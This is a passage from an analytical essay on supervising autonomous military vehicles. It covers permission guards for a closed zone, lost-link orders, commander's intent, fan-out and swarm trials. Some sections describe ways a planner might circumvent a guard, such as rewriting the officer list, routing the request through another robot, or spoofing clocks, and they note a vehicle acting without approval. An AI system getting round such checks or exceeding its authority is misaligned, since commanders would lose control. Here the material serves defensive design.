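4. The aircraft confirms that the issuer is on the list for this zone, that it is itself the holder, that it has the same version of the map, and that the permission's number is higher than any it has already accepted.
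5. The aircraft stores the permission in a guard like those in KAoS, placed between the route planner and the flight controls.
6. Each time the planner tries to enter the zone, the guard checks the remaining conditions and either lets the aircraft through or turns it back.

The guard's test at the boundary is short enough to write out:

```
allow entry  ⇔   permission 4417 passed the checks on arrival
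             ∧   now ≥ 23:15
             ∧   now + crossing time + clock error ≤ 00:15
             ∧   altitude > 3,000 m
```

The third line prevents the aircraft from entering legally and then being over the village when the permission runs out.

The link drops at 23:20. On the earlier figures, a crossing takes five minutes and a useful look at a road takes ten, so the aircraft starts its crossings at 23:15, 23:30, 23:45 and 00:00. The next crossing would run from 00:15 to 00:20, so the guard blocks it. By then the aircraft is back over the southern road. It last saw the northern road at 00:00, so the 30-minute limit for that road passes at 00:30. The commander might well have extended the permission if he had been in contact, but the aircraft doesn't have to predict whether he would.

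The same checks deal with most of the false or misdirected permissions that the aircraft might receive:

| Permission the aircraft receives | Check that applies | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Forged by an intruder without a key | Signature | Rejected |
| A recording of last night's permission | Validity period and number | Rejected |
| The lost northern aircraft's permission, relayed by the robot | Holder | Rejected |
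| Properly signed by the second commander | List of officers for the zone | Rejected unless he is on the list |
| Signed by an enemy who has captured the commander's station | None | Accepted |

The captured station is the serious weakness, because a signature shows which key was used but not who used it. Headquarters can cancel the key, but an aircraft with no link won't receive the cancellation. The army could require signatures from two separate stations, so that an enemy would have to capture both, but legitimate permissions would then also need both stations to be working.

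The aircraft also needs a reliable clock. If it takes the time from satellites, an enemy who imitates their signal could set the clock back and make an expired permission valid again. An internal clock that never runs backwards would prevent most such attacks.

The commander has to judge how long a permission should last. If he wants to withdraw a one-hour permission at a random moment after the link has dropped, the aircraft will go on using it for another 30 minutes on average. A ten-minute permission would reduce that to five minutes. But if the link dropped at 23:20, a ten-minute permission from 23:15 would have let the aircraft cross once and then expired, leaving it on the northern side with no short way back.

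This arrangement combines parts of both designs. People outside the aircraft decide who has authority, and they can read the list and the permission. The aircraft checks the permission, since nobody else can do so during a lost link. Its planner doesn't need a theory of obligation, and a laboratory can test the guard by sending it a few hundred valid and invalid permissions. The makers would still have to agree on the fields, the map and what counts as entering the zone, but these are a small part of the shared definition that Soar Technology wanted.

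Two properly signed orders can conflict if standing orders let a second commander take over the aircraft. Signatures can't resolve that conflict, so the aircraft also needs a ranking of duties, which someone has to load before the mission.

### Orders for the time out of contact

Devitt proposes a fuller way to settle such matters in advance. She models it on the advance care directive, in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. An *advance control directive* would authorise a machine's actions for a period when nobody can intervene. The commander would prepare it with lawyers, engineers and simulation experts. In simulation, they could slow down a very fast operation, such as a cyber defence, to examine each decision, and speed up a very slow one, such as a long undersea patrol, to keep people's attention.

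Devitt lists nine kinds of content, and each state would determine the details:

- the machine's capabilities and vulnerabilities
- the conditions in which it will operate
- the missions it may carry out, with their parameters
- legal obligations and other rules of governance
- the commander's goals, values and attitude to risk
- the division of responsibility between the manufacturer and the commander
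- safety procedures
- plans for recovering a damaged machine
- records for a later review

Dividing responsibility this way would be especially useful at the river. A manufacturer decides whether its planner treats a forbidden route as impossible, and the commander may not know about that decision. A directive would give him a reason to find out before he signs. It could also specify whether the village permission passes to a surviving aircraft and which other officers may take control of that aircraft. Devitt wants commanders to be accountable for inaction too, for example when an uncrewed vessel could help a stranded boat but would reveal its position by doing so.

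Devitt acknowledges that the medical comparison also gives reasons for doubt. Advance care directives have helped some patients, but much evidence suggests that they don't lead to the outcomes that matter. Patients' conditions change quickly, and discussing every combination of illness and treatment beforehand is very hard. Battles are at least as unpredictable. A commander also can't take moral responsibility for a directive if he received only part of the relevant information.

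Devitt answers that designers can restrict a machine more than a patient or a doctor can be restricted. She writes that the system won't be able to change its mind or deviate from the actions it has authority to take. Much of the proposal depends on this assumption. Elsewhere in the chapter, she accepts that a contract may not fully explain a machine's emergent behaviour and that it is still an open question whether autonomous systems are predictable enough.

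In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) borrow Devitt's term but would give the machine more freedom. They want commanders to state their intent, set limits and an acceptable level of risk, and leave the method to the machine. They object to continuous human control because it needs a permanent communications link, which an enemy can attack.

Their fictional example is about a ground vehicle that has to carry an unconscious soldier to surgery. It presents three routes, and the commander picks one that runs partly under trees. The order puts concealment ahead of speed. If the vehicle leaves the planned route and this adds more than 5% to the journey time, it must notify the commander with a recommendation. The journey then goes as follows:

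1. The track is dustier than expected, so the vehicle slows down to stay hidden. This adds 2% to 3%, and the commander agrees with the decision.
2. A fallen tree blocks the track. The detour adds 7%, so the vehicle sends a message to seek guidance.
3. The message doesn't get through. The vehicle takes the detour without waiting for an answer.
4. Partway round, the commander receives the message and approves the detour.

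Most officers would probably want a human driver to do the same, but approval at step 4 doesn't establish that the vehicle had authority at step 3. The order required a notification and a recommendation but didn't specify what to do if no answer came. Hepworth and colleagues let the vehicle fill that gap from the commander's intent, which was to save the soldier, stay hidden and avoid delay. An aircraft at the river could likewise infer that the commander's intent was to watch both roads, and fly over the village.

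An order can prevent this by marking which limits a machine may exceed when it can't reach anyone. The 5% limit on delay could be one of them, but the closed zone would not be. The order should also specify how to add up delays. If the dust and the detour count together, the journey takes 9% to 10% longer, and even a 4% detour would have broken the limit.

Hepworth and colleagues use the example to revise an earlier assessment of which principles of military command apply to machines. They conclude that commander's intent, mission orders and a bounded form of initiative apply, but mutual trust does not. Because the vehicle in the example is invented, the story only illustrates this conclusion and isn't evidence for it. They argue more convincingly that real use would require a "machine-actionable encoding" of the actions, the constraints and the commander's intent. They agree with Wood and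 colleagues on this, and suggest an ontology for human-machine teams as a starting point.

### Knowing a limit and keeping to it

A machine can exceed its authority even if it has a perfect definition of that authority. A definition of obligation lets an observer recognise disobedience but doesn't prevent it.

How much this matters depends on the type of planner. In a hand-coded planner, the closed zone can be a condition in the code, and the planner will never evaluate a route that breaks it unless there is a bug. A planner trained on examples or rewards may only have a strong tendency to avoid the zone. Testers can measure that tendency in the situations they try, but they may not try the loss of an aircraft together with a jammed radio.

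The guard should be outside the planner, even though both are on the same aircraft. The planner shouldn't be able to change the guard's program, clock or stored keys, which probably means running the guard on a separate processor. If the planner can rewrite the list of officers who may open the zone, checking signatures won't stop it from opening the zone without authorization.

A guard can also enforce only what it can measure. It can compare a position with a boundary or a time with a deadline, but it can't check whether an action defeats the purpose of a rule. If the commander closed the zone to avoid frightening the villagers, an aircraft that circled just outside the boundary all night would pass every check and still frighten them. To prevent this, the commander would have to close a larger area or set a minimum distance. The planner could also get around the rule by sending the robot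 a request to drive into the village. The aircraft's guard would pass this on as an ordinary request, so the robot needs its own guard that enforces the same zone.

A buyer can test for some of this by connecting the guard to a planner built to reach the village by any means, then flying the two together in a simulator with the radio link switched off.

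## What a human supervisor gains and loses

If an aircraft reliably keeps to its limits, its commander can spend less time watching it and more time on other vehicles. Soar Technology wanted one person to control several platforms. A shared language helps with that only if it reduces the work that takes up the person's time.

### How many vehicles one person can handle

Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, proposed a simple estimate in 2004. Fan-out is the number of robots that one person can control at once:

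```
fan-out  =  activity time / interaction time
```

Activity time is how long a robot makes useful progress after a command. Interaction time is how long the person spends on that robot, and giving the command is usually a small part of it. The person also has to notice which robot needs help, remember what it was doing and work out what it should do next.

As an invented example, suppose a commander can leave each aircraft alone for 10 minutes and then needs 2 minutes to deal with it. If the aircraft keeps watching its road during those 2 minutes, its activity time is 12 minutes and the fan-out is 12 / 2 = 6. If it stops watching until the commander has finished, its activity time is 10 minutes and the fan-out is 10 / 2 = 5.

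Olsen and Wood tested the idea with simulated robots searching a maze. Eight people each ran eight races, with 18 robots available and prizes for the fastest. The *simple* robots stopped at any obstacle, the *bounce* robots tried to get round it, and the *plan* robots worked out a path through whatever lay within sensor range. The averages were:

| Robot | Activity time | Robots active at once (fan-out) | Interaction effort |
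|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 4.36 | 1.46 | 3.06 |
| Bounce | 7.82 | 2.94 | 2.77 |
| Plan | 14.42 | 5.11 | 2.88 |

Nobody can time what happens in a person's head, so Olsen and Wood calculated interaction effort by dividing activity time by fan-out. Because the effort values come from the formula, they can't confirm it by themselves. Olsen and Wood could still check whether effort stayed the same across robots with the same controls, and it roughly did. With a smaller screen that people had to scroll, effort rose by 25% to 46%, and the simple robots no longer fitted the pattern. People were then driving about one robot at a time, which is a different kind of work.

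These experiments varied the robots' abilities, the difficulty of the maze and the interface, but not any language between robots. With fewer obstacles, the fan-out for the plan robots rose from 5.11 to 9.09, so fan-out measured in one mission is a poor guide to fan-out in another.

Trust also affected how much attention people gave the robots. Olsen and Wood first measured how long a robot could run before it got stuck, and found that this overestimated how long people left it alone. People stepped in early when they saw a dead end ahead, and often didn't trust the robots to handle small problems. A commander who doubts that an aircraft will stay out of the village will likewise keep checking on it, however good its guard is.

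### When the vehicles have to coordinate

The fan-out formula treats each vehicle as a separate job. At the river, the vehicles need information from each other, and the commander has to relay it if they can't exchange it themselves.

Suppose each vehicle still needs 2 minutes of his time in every 12, and that he also spends *c* minutes on each pair of vehicles, relaying reports and keeping them out of each other's way. He can handle *n* vehicles if

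```
2n  +  c · n(n − 1)/2   ≤   12
```

| Time spent on each pair | Vehicles he can handle |
|---|---|
| None | 6 |
| 12 seconds | 5 |
| 30 seconds | 4 |
| 1 minute | 3 |

The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of vehicles, so even short messages add up to a heavy communication load. Real teams have a lighter load than this table shows when only neighbouring vehicles have to coordinate.

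For the supervisor, the strongest argument for joint goals is that he doesn't have to relay news between machines. If a joint goal already requires the robot to report the crash to the southern aircraft, the commander doesn't have to. He may still want to hear about it, but receiving one report takes less time than communicating with each machine.

A supervisor can sometimes handle fewer vehicles when they coordinate badly than when they don't coordinate at all. Suppose two makers use different rules for replacing a lost aircraft, so two survivors both fly to the northern road and he has to send one back. If such conflicts mean he can leave each vehicle alone for only 4 minutes instead of 10, the activity time falls to 6 minutes and the fan-out to three vehicles. He could have handled four by relaying every message himself, at 30 seconds for each pair of vehicles.

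### Plays and the hundred-robot trials

A commander can also save time by giving one order for a whole task. Christopher Miller and Raja Parasuraman compared this to a sports coach calling a play by name. The team already knows the parts, so the coach only has to say what is different this time. At the river, a commander might call "watch crossing", set the maximum gap himself and leave the choice of aircraft to the software. The US Air Force Research Laboratory built its IMPACT control station around plays for air, ground and surface vehicles.

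A play is a small vocabulary shared by a person and a planner. The planner can translate each part of the play into commands for a particular machine, so comparing plays with steering each vehicle by hand tests how the person gives orders but not whether the vehicles need a common language among themselves.

The largest test of this style of command came from OFFSET, a DARPA programme on swarms in cities. Adams, Hamell and Walker (2023), in *Can A Single Human Supervise A Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?*, studied one team's final exercise, held in November 2021 in a mock town at Fort Campbell. The commander wore a virtual-reality headset and couldn't see the real vehicles. He gave orders called tactics, such as surveying a building, and a central program called the dispatcher could pick nearby drones with the right cameras. Fresh drones could automatically replace those with low batteries.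 The team had also prepared mission plans, which the commander started one phase at a time.

Adams and colleagues estimated the commander's workload every five seconds from sensors for heart rate, breathing, posture, speech and noise. A score of 60 or more out of 100 counted as overload. Only 3.2% of 12,181 usable estimates reached that level, or about half an hour in 17 hours. They answered yes to the question in their paper's title.

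That answer contradicts some older expectations. Adams told IEEE Spectrum that in earlier work, workload rose with the number of ground robots, often at the expense of performance. She pointed out that drones meet fewer obstacles than ground robots.

A small group of vehicles that doesn't respond to commands can be harder to supervise than a much larger group that does. On 17 November, the radio network kept failing, and the commander was overloaded for more than four minutes while trying to issue tactics that didn't go through, the longest such period in the trials. The team had just restarted with 30 simulated vehicles. Less than half an hour later, the same commander had over 100 simulated vehicles at work, and his workload stayed mostly in the normal range.

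The other commander reported feeling "red lined" when he couldn't trust the dispatcher to choose vehicles. The team was flying real and simulated drones together, and the dispatcher would assign either kind, so the commander had to pick out simulated ones by hand. He knew that launching a real one by mistake could endanger the safety staff nearby. The dispatcher apparently had no way to apply the limit "simulated drones only". Adding that term to the shared vocabulary might have relieved him more than a better display.

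The headline result warrants caution. Both commanders had helped develop the system and had worked on the project since 2017. Adams and colleagues couldn't measure visual workload because the headset had no eye tracker, so they used average values from a model of one person supervising one aircraft. Vision was probably among the heaviest demands on a commander surrounded by a virtual town. Although only one person at a time commanded the swarm, others changed batteries, watched for accidents, ran the dispatcher and sometimes told the commander which tactics to issue.

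The trials also used one interface and one set of tactics. Weather, faults and the number of vehicles varied, but the trials tested no other language or model of teamwork.

### Flights with the link down

Fan-out is not the relevant measure during a link outage, because the vehicles have to work without the supervisor until the link is restored.

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme set out to build aircraft that could do this. At the time, most military drones needed continuous control by a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by many analysts, according to DARPA's *CODE* page. DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018) describes flights over Arizona that year in which the aircraft shared information, divided up objectives and changed their plans when new threats appeared. A human mission commander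 gave them the objectives, according to SpaceWar's *CODE demonstrates autonomy and collaboration with minimal human commands*.

The tests used up to six real aircraft and 24 virtual ones. Unmanned Systems Technology's *DARPA Demonstrates UAS Autonomy and Collaboration* (2018) reported that the aircraft "retained mission plan intent" and pursued their objectives without live direction when communications were degraded or denied. In a final demonstration the following February, six real aircraft and up to 14 virtual ones flew four runs. DARPA (2019) reported that they met their objectives even with communications offline and satellite navigation unavailable.

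This is encouraging for the river mission, because aircraft can continue and adapt a plan when nobody is directing them. But the accounts come from the sponsor and describe successes without giving failure rates. "Intent" here means keeping to a mission plan's objectives, which is much narrower than what an officer usually means by the word. The tests varied the communications and the threats, but they didn't compare CODE's way of sharing plans with another one or combine CODE with aircraft running a competitor's software.

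### A language for people and machines

Researchers at TNO built a shared language for commanders and machines. *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming*, by van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, describes it as part of a software layer that engineers can add to an existing autonomous system. Its message layout comes from the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents, and its performatives include *inform*, *query*, *request*, *propose*, *accept* and *reject*.

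The language lets a machine do more than obey an order or fail to carry it out. Suppose the commander orders a drone back to the command post, but its battery is too low for the trip, the route runs through enemy fire, or it is about to finish a photograph that someone else ordered. The designers want the drone to be able to point out the problem or suggest an alternative. This could prevent a serious mistake, but each suggestion takes some of the commander's time. Frequent negotiation over minor tasks would lower his fan-out, the number of machines he can supervise at once.

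Lasting rules take the form of work agreements, a version of the public commitments that Singh proposed. One of the TNO examples prohibits a drone from flying above a village. A machine can reject a proposed agreement, which works better among colleagues than in an army. The closed zone at the river has to bind the aircraft whether or not the aircraft accepts it, so the zone would belong among the fixed rules that engineers can also configure in advance.

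Each system needs a *semantic anchor*, a piece of code that connects a term in the language to something in the machine's own program. van Diggelen and colleagues give two ways to stop a vehicle from turning left:

```
program with a switch for each turn:
    prohibited(turn_left)  →  tl_permitted = false

program with a map of how desirable each place is:
    prohibited(turn_left)  →  low desirability for places to the left
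```

The switch blocks the left turn, but the map only makes it unattractive, so a vehicle with nowhere better to go may still turn left. Two makers could anchor the commander's ban on entering the village differently, and he would see the same sentence on his screen for both aircraft. Van Diggelen and colleagues regard anchoring as an open problem for neural networks, which have no single variable that stands for "left".

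The definitions are inconsistent about *inform* messages. The list of message types defines *inform* as giving someone information, but a worked example translates an *inform* message into a duty on the receiver to send information back, which is what a *query* should do. This is probably an editing mistake, but a maker who followed the example would build something different from one who followed the list.

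The TNO team tried the language in a simulation of drones guarding a military base. When a drone detects something, the software estimates how relevant the detection is and how busy the base commander is. It then decides whether to notify him, and whether to use text or speech. The screens stay almost empty until something needs attention. If the drones find a suspicious contact, the camera images open and the commander and the drones classify the contact together.

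This arrangement takes up less of the commander's attention, but the designers acknowledge that he knows little about the situation while all is well and has to catch up fast when something goes wrong. At the river, software that classified him as too busy might hold back the report of the crash. The designers present the prototype as a proof of concept and leave methods for validating such systems to later work. The prototype shows that the parts can run together, but not whether an officer would supervise better with them.

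### Making dependence explicit

A commander who takes over a mission halfway through needs to know which tasks depend on which. *Interdependence design principles in practice* (2022), from the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, which also developed KAoS, presents a structure for recording this, called a joint activity graph. Each task in the graph has five parts: its subtasks, a rule for combining their results, its inputs, its outputs, and the connections that carry data between tasks. In simplified form, the river mission might be:

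```
watch-crossing
    subtasks:      watch(north_road),  watch(south_road)
    combine:       succeeds only if both succeed
    inputs:        end time, closed zones
    outputs:       when each road was last seen
    connections:   closed zones  →  each watch
                   last-seen times  →  outputs of watch-crossing
```

The graph doesn't specify who does what. A separate program tracks the team, each member's tasks and their progress during the mission, so when the northern aircraft is lost, the team can replace it without anyone rewriting the mission. The commander can also see that nobody is assigned to `watch(north_road)` and that the whole task fails without it.

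The graph's connections help determine who needs which information. If an engineer unit uses the last-seen times to decide when to cross the river, the graph links its task to the watch. A vehicle that loses sight of the northern road can follow that link to learn that it should tell the engineers. Tambe's pilots already weighed whether a message was worth sending, and the graph adds a record of why a teammate would need it.

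The developers tested the method with mixed teams of uncrewed aircraft and ground vehicles playing capture the flag, a fast game against an opponent. A graph shows only the dependencies that its designer entered or that follow from the structure, so if nobody records that the engineers rely on the watch, the news still won't reach them.

### What an officer means

Both designs assume that a commander can express what he wants in the design's terms. The US Army Research Laboratory studied how well this works between people before trying it with robots. *Defining “Soldier Intent” in a Human–Robot Natural Language Interaction Context* (Holder, 2017) reviews the evidence, which is discouraging.

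In Shattuck's field experiment, battalion commanders wrote orders that included a statement of intent, and company commanders planned from them. An outsider then sent the companies unexpected news. In one case, the companies could no longer carry out their task but could still serve its purpose. In another, they had finished early and easily. The battalion commanders judged whether each response matched their intent. In 32 episodes, they accepted 17 responses, and six of those were poor matches. Officers who had worked together longer did no better.

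Some of the mismatches arose because battalion and company commanders disagreed about the meaning of key terms, including "delay". Formal definitions could help, and machines could apply them more consistently than officers who learned the terms in different units.

A shared language would help less when the problem is what the commander's statement leaves out. Suppose the commander orders both roads watched because he wants warning of an attack on the engineers. The engineers cross early, while the aircraft watching the roads still has fuel. The aircraft can't determine from exact definitions of "watch" and "road" whether to follow the engineers, stay or go home. A formal vocabulary can even hide the gap, because an order with every field filled in looks complete.

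Holder also describes an experiment by Winner and colleagues that did vary the language. Some participants received an intent statement that named particular courses of action, while others received one that set out priorities, such as how much risk to accept. Those given priorities agreed more about what the commander meant and adapted better. The participants were people, so the result may not carry over to aircraft, but it suggests that an order language should let a supervisor rank priorities, such as putting keeping out of the village above watching both roads, and watching one road above watching none.

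Holder expects soldiers to want robots to show "disciplined initiative", which means adapting a plan while still serving its purpose. People do this by drawing on a great deal of knowledge that isn't in the statement, some from the rest of the written order and some from training. Someone has to decide which of that knowledge to give a robot, and Holder doubts that one list would suit every mission.

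### Trust and review

Reports in familiar terms appeal mostly because they are easier to read than a table of sensor values, but an officer may read more into them than the machine can support. A commander knows roughly how far to trust a sergeant who says he understands an order. TNO's language has a message called *understood*, which confirms that the receiver got the information and interpreted it correctly. But a machine that has misinterpreted a message may well send the same confirmation, because it cannot detect its mistake. TNO also gave its swarm a single avatar that talks with the commander, which is convenient but might make a collection of programs seem more like one competent subordinate than it is.

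*Understood* would be more useful if the machine also read back its current plan, as people do with spoken orders. Reading the plan takes time, so the commander might ask for it only when an order changes a limit.

Fast delegation also leaves a supervisor little time to check each order. On one day of the OFFSET trials, a commander issued 14 tactics within a minute or two. If a proper check took 20 seconds per tactic, checking all 14 would have taken 4 minutes and 40 seconds. An officer working at that pace can approve a list of tactics but can hardly consider each one.

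Plays ease this somewhat, because officers can study a play before the mission and then check only the details that differ. But combining plays can still produce surprises. Two plays that are harmless on their own might send aircraft through the same airspace, or leave a road without a drone because both plays rely on the same one.

A commander working at his full fan-out has no spare time. In the earlier example, six aircraft at 2 minutes each fill all 12 minutes, while four leave him 4 minutes to read replies, think about the enemy or deal with a crash. Whetten, Goodrich and Guo studied several people supervising robots together, and their simulation suggested that operators may be more effective below their maximum capacity. If an army uses a better language to give each officer more vehicles, up to the limit, he loses the time he would have used to supervise them.

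A second commander can help if the two divide the work clearly. On the last day at Fort Campbell, both commanders ran the swarm together, one taking the west of the town and the other the east. Adams and colleagues had workload data for only one of them, whose estimated workload stayed normal throughout, although he reported some of his highest levels of stress. Neither commander could see the other's orders until they were sent. Near the end, when both were sending drones to the east side, they had to coordinate by talking across the room.

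### What a commander has to be able to ask

That shift also left a gap in the records. The log didn't show which commander had issued a tactic, and some tactics from the mission plan were missing from it. This was a nuisance in a research exercise, but after a real mission nobody would be able to tell from the log who had sent an aircraft over the village.

Hepworth and colleagues list four functions of mission command, the practice of telling subordinates what to achieve and leaving the method to them. A commander establishes the intent, settles roles and relationships, sets rules and constraints, and monitors progress. After a lost link, he has to recover all of this from the machines. Suppose the link at the river returns at 01:00, and standing orders had allowed the second commander to take the aircraft because his convoy was under fire. The exchange should go something like this:

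| Question | Answer from the aircraft's records |
|---|---|
| Who ordered this? | The second commander, at 00:20, under the standing order for troops under fire |
| Under what limits? | The village is closed; permission 4417 ran out at 00:15 |
| Who is committed? | The aircraft to the convoy, the robot to the southern road, nobody to the northern road |
| What has changed? | The shooting stopped at 00:50, so the reason for the second commander's order has gone |

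Each answer depends on information the makers agreed to store. The aircraft must store the sender's identity and the rule that gave him authority, not just a priority number. It must also store when each permission expires. The team can report that nobody is watching the northern road only if it keeps a record of commitments that covers more than one vehicle. The aircraft can recognise that the shooting matters only if the order included the reason for it.

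These records don't require every machine to reason in the same logic. An orchestrator could keep them while the link works, and each vehicle could keep its own part for when the link fails. If the commander has to piece the answers together from a map and three manufacturers' logs, he will need several minutes per vehicle each time the link returns. He may also give an order before he has finished, and call the aircraft back to a road while the convoy is still operating as if it has cover.
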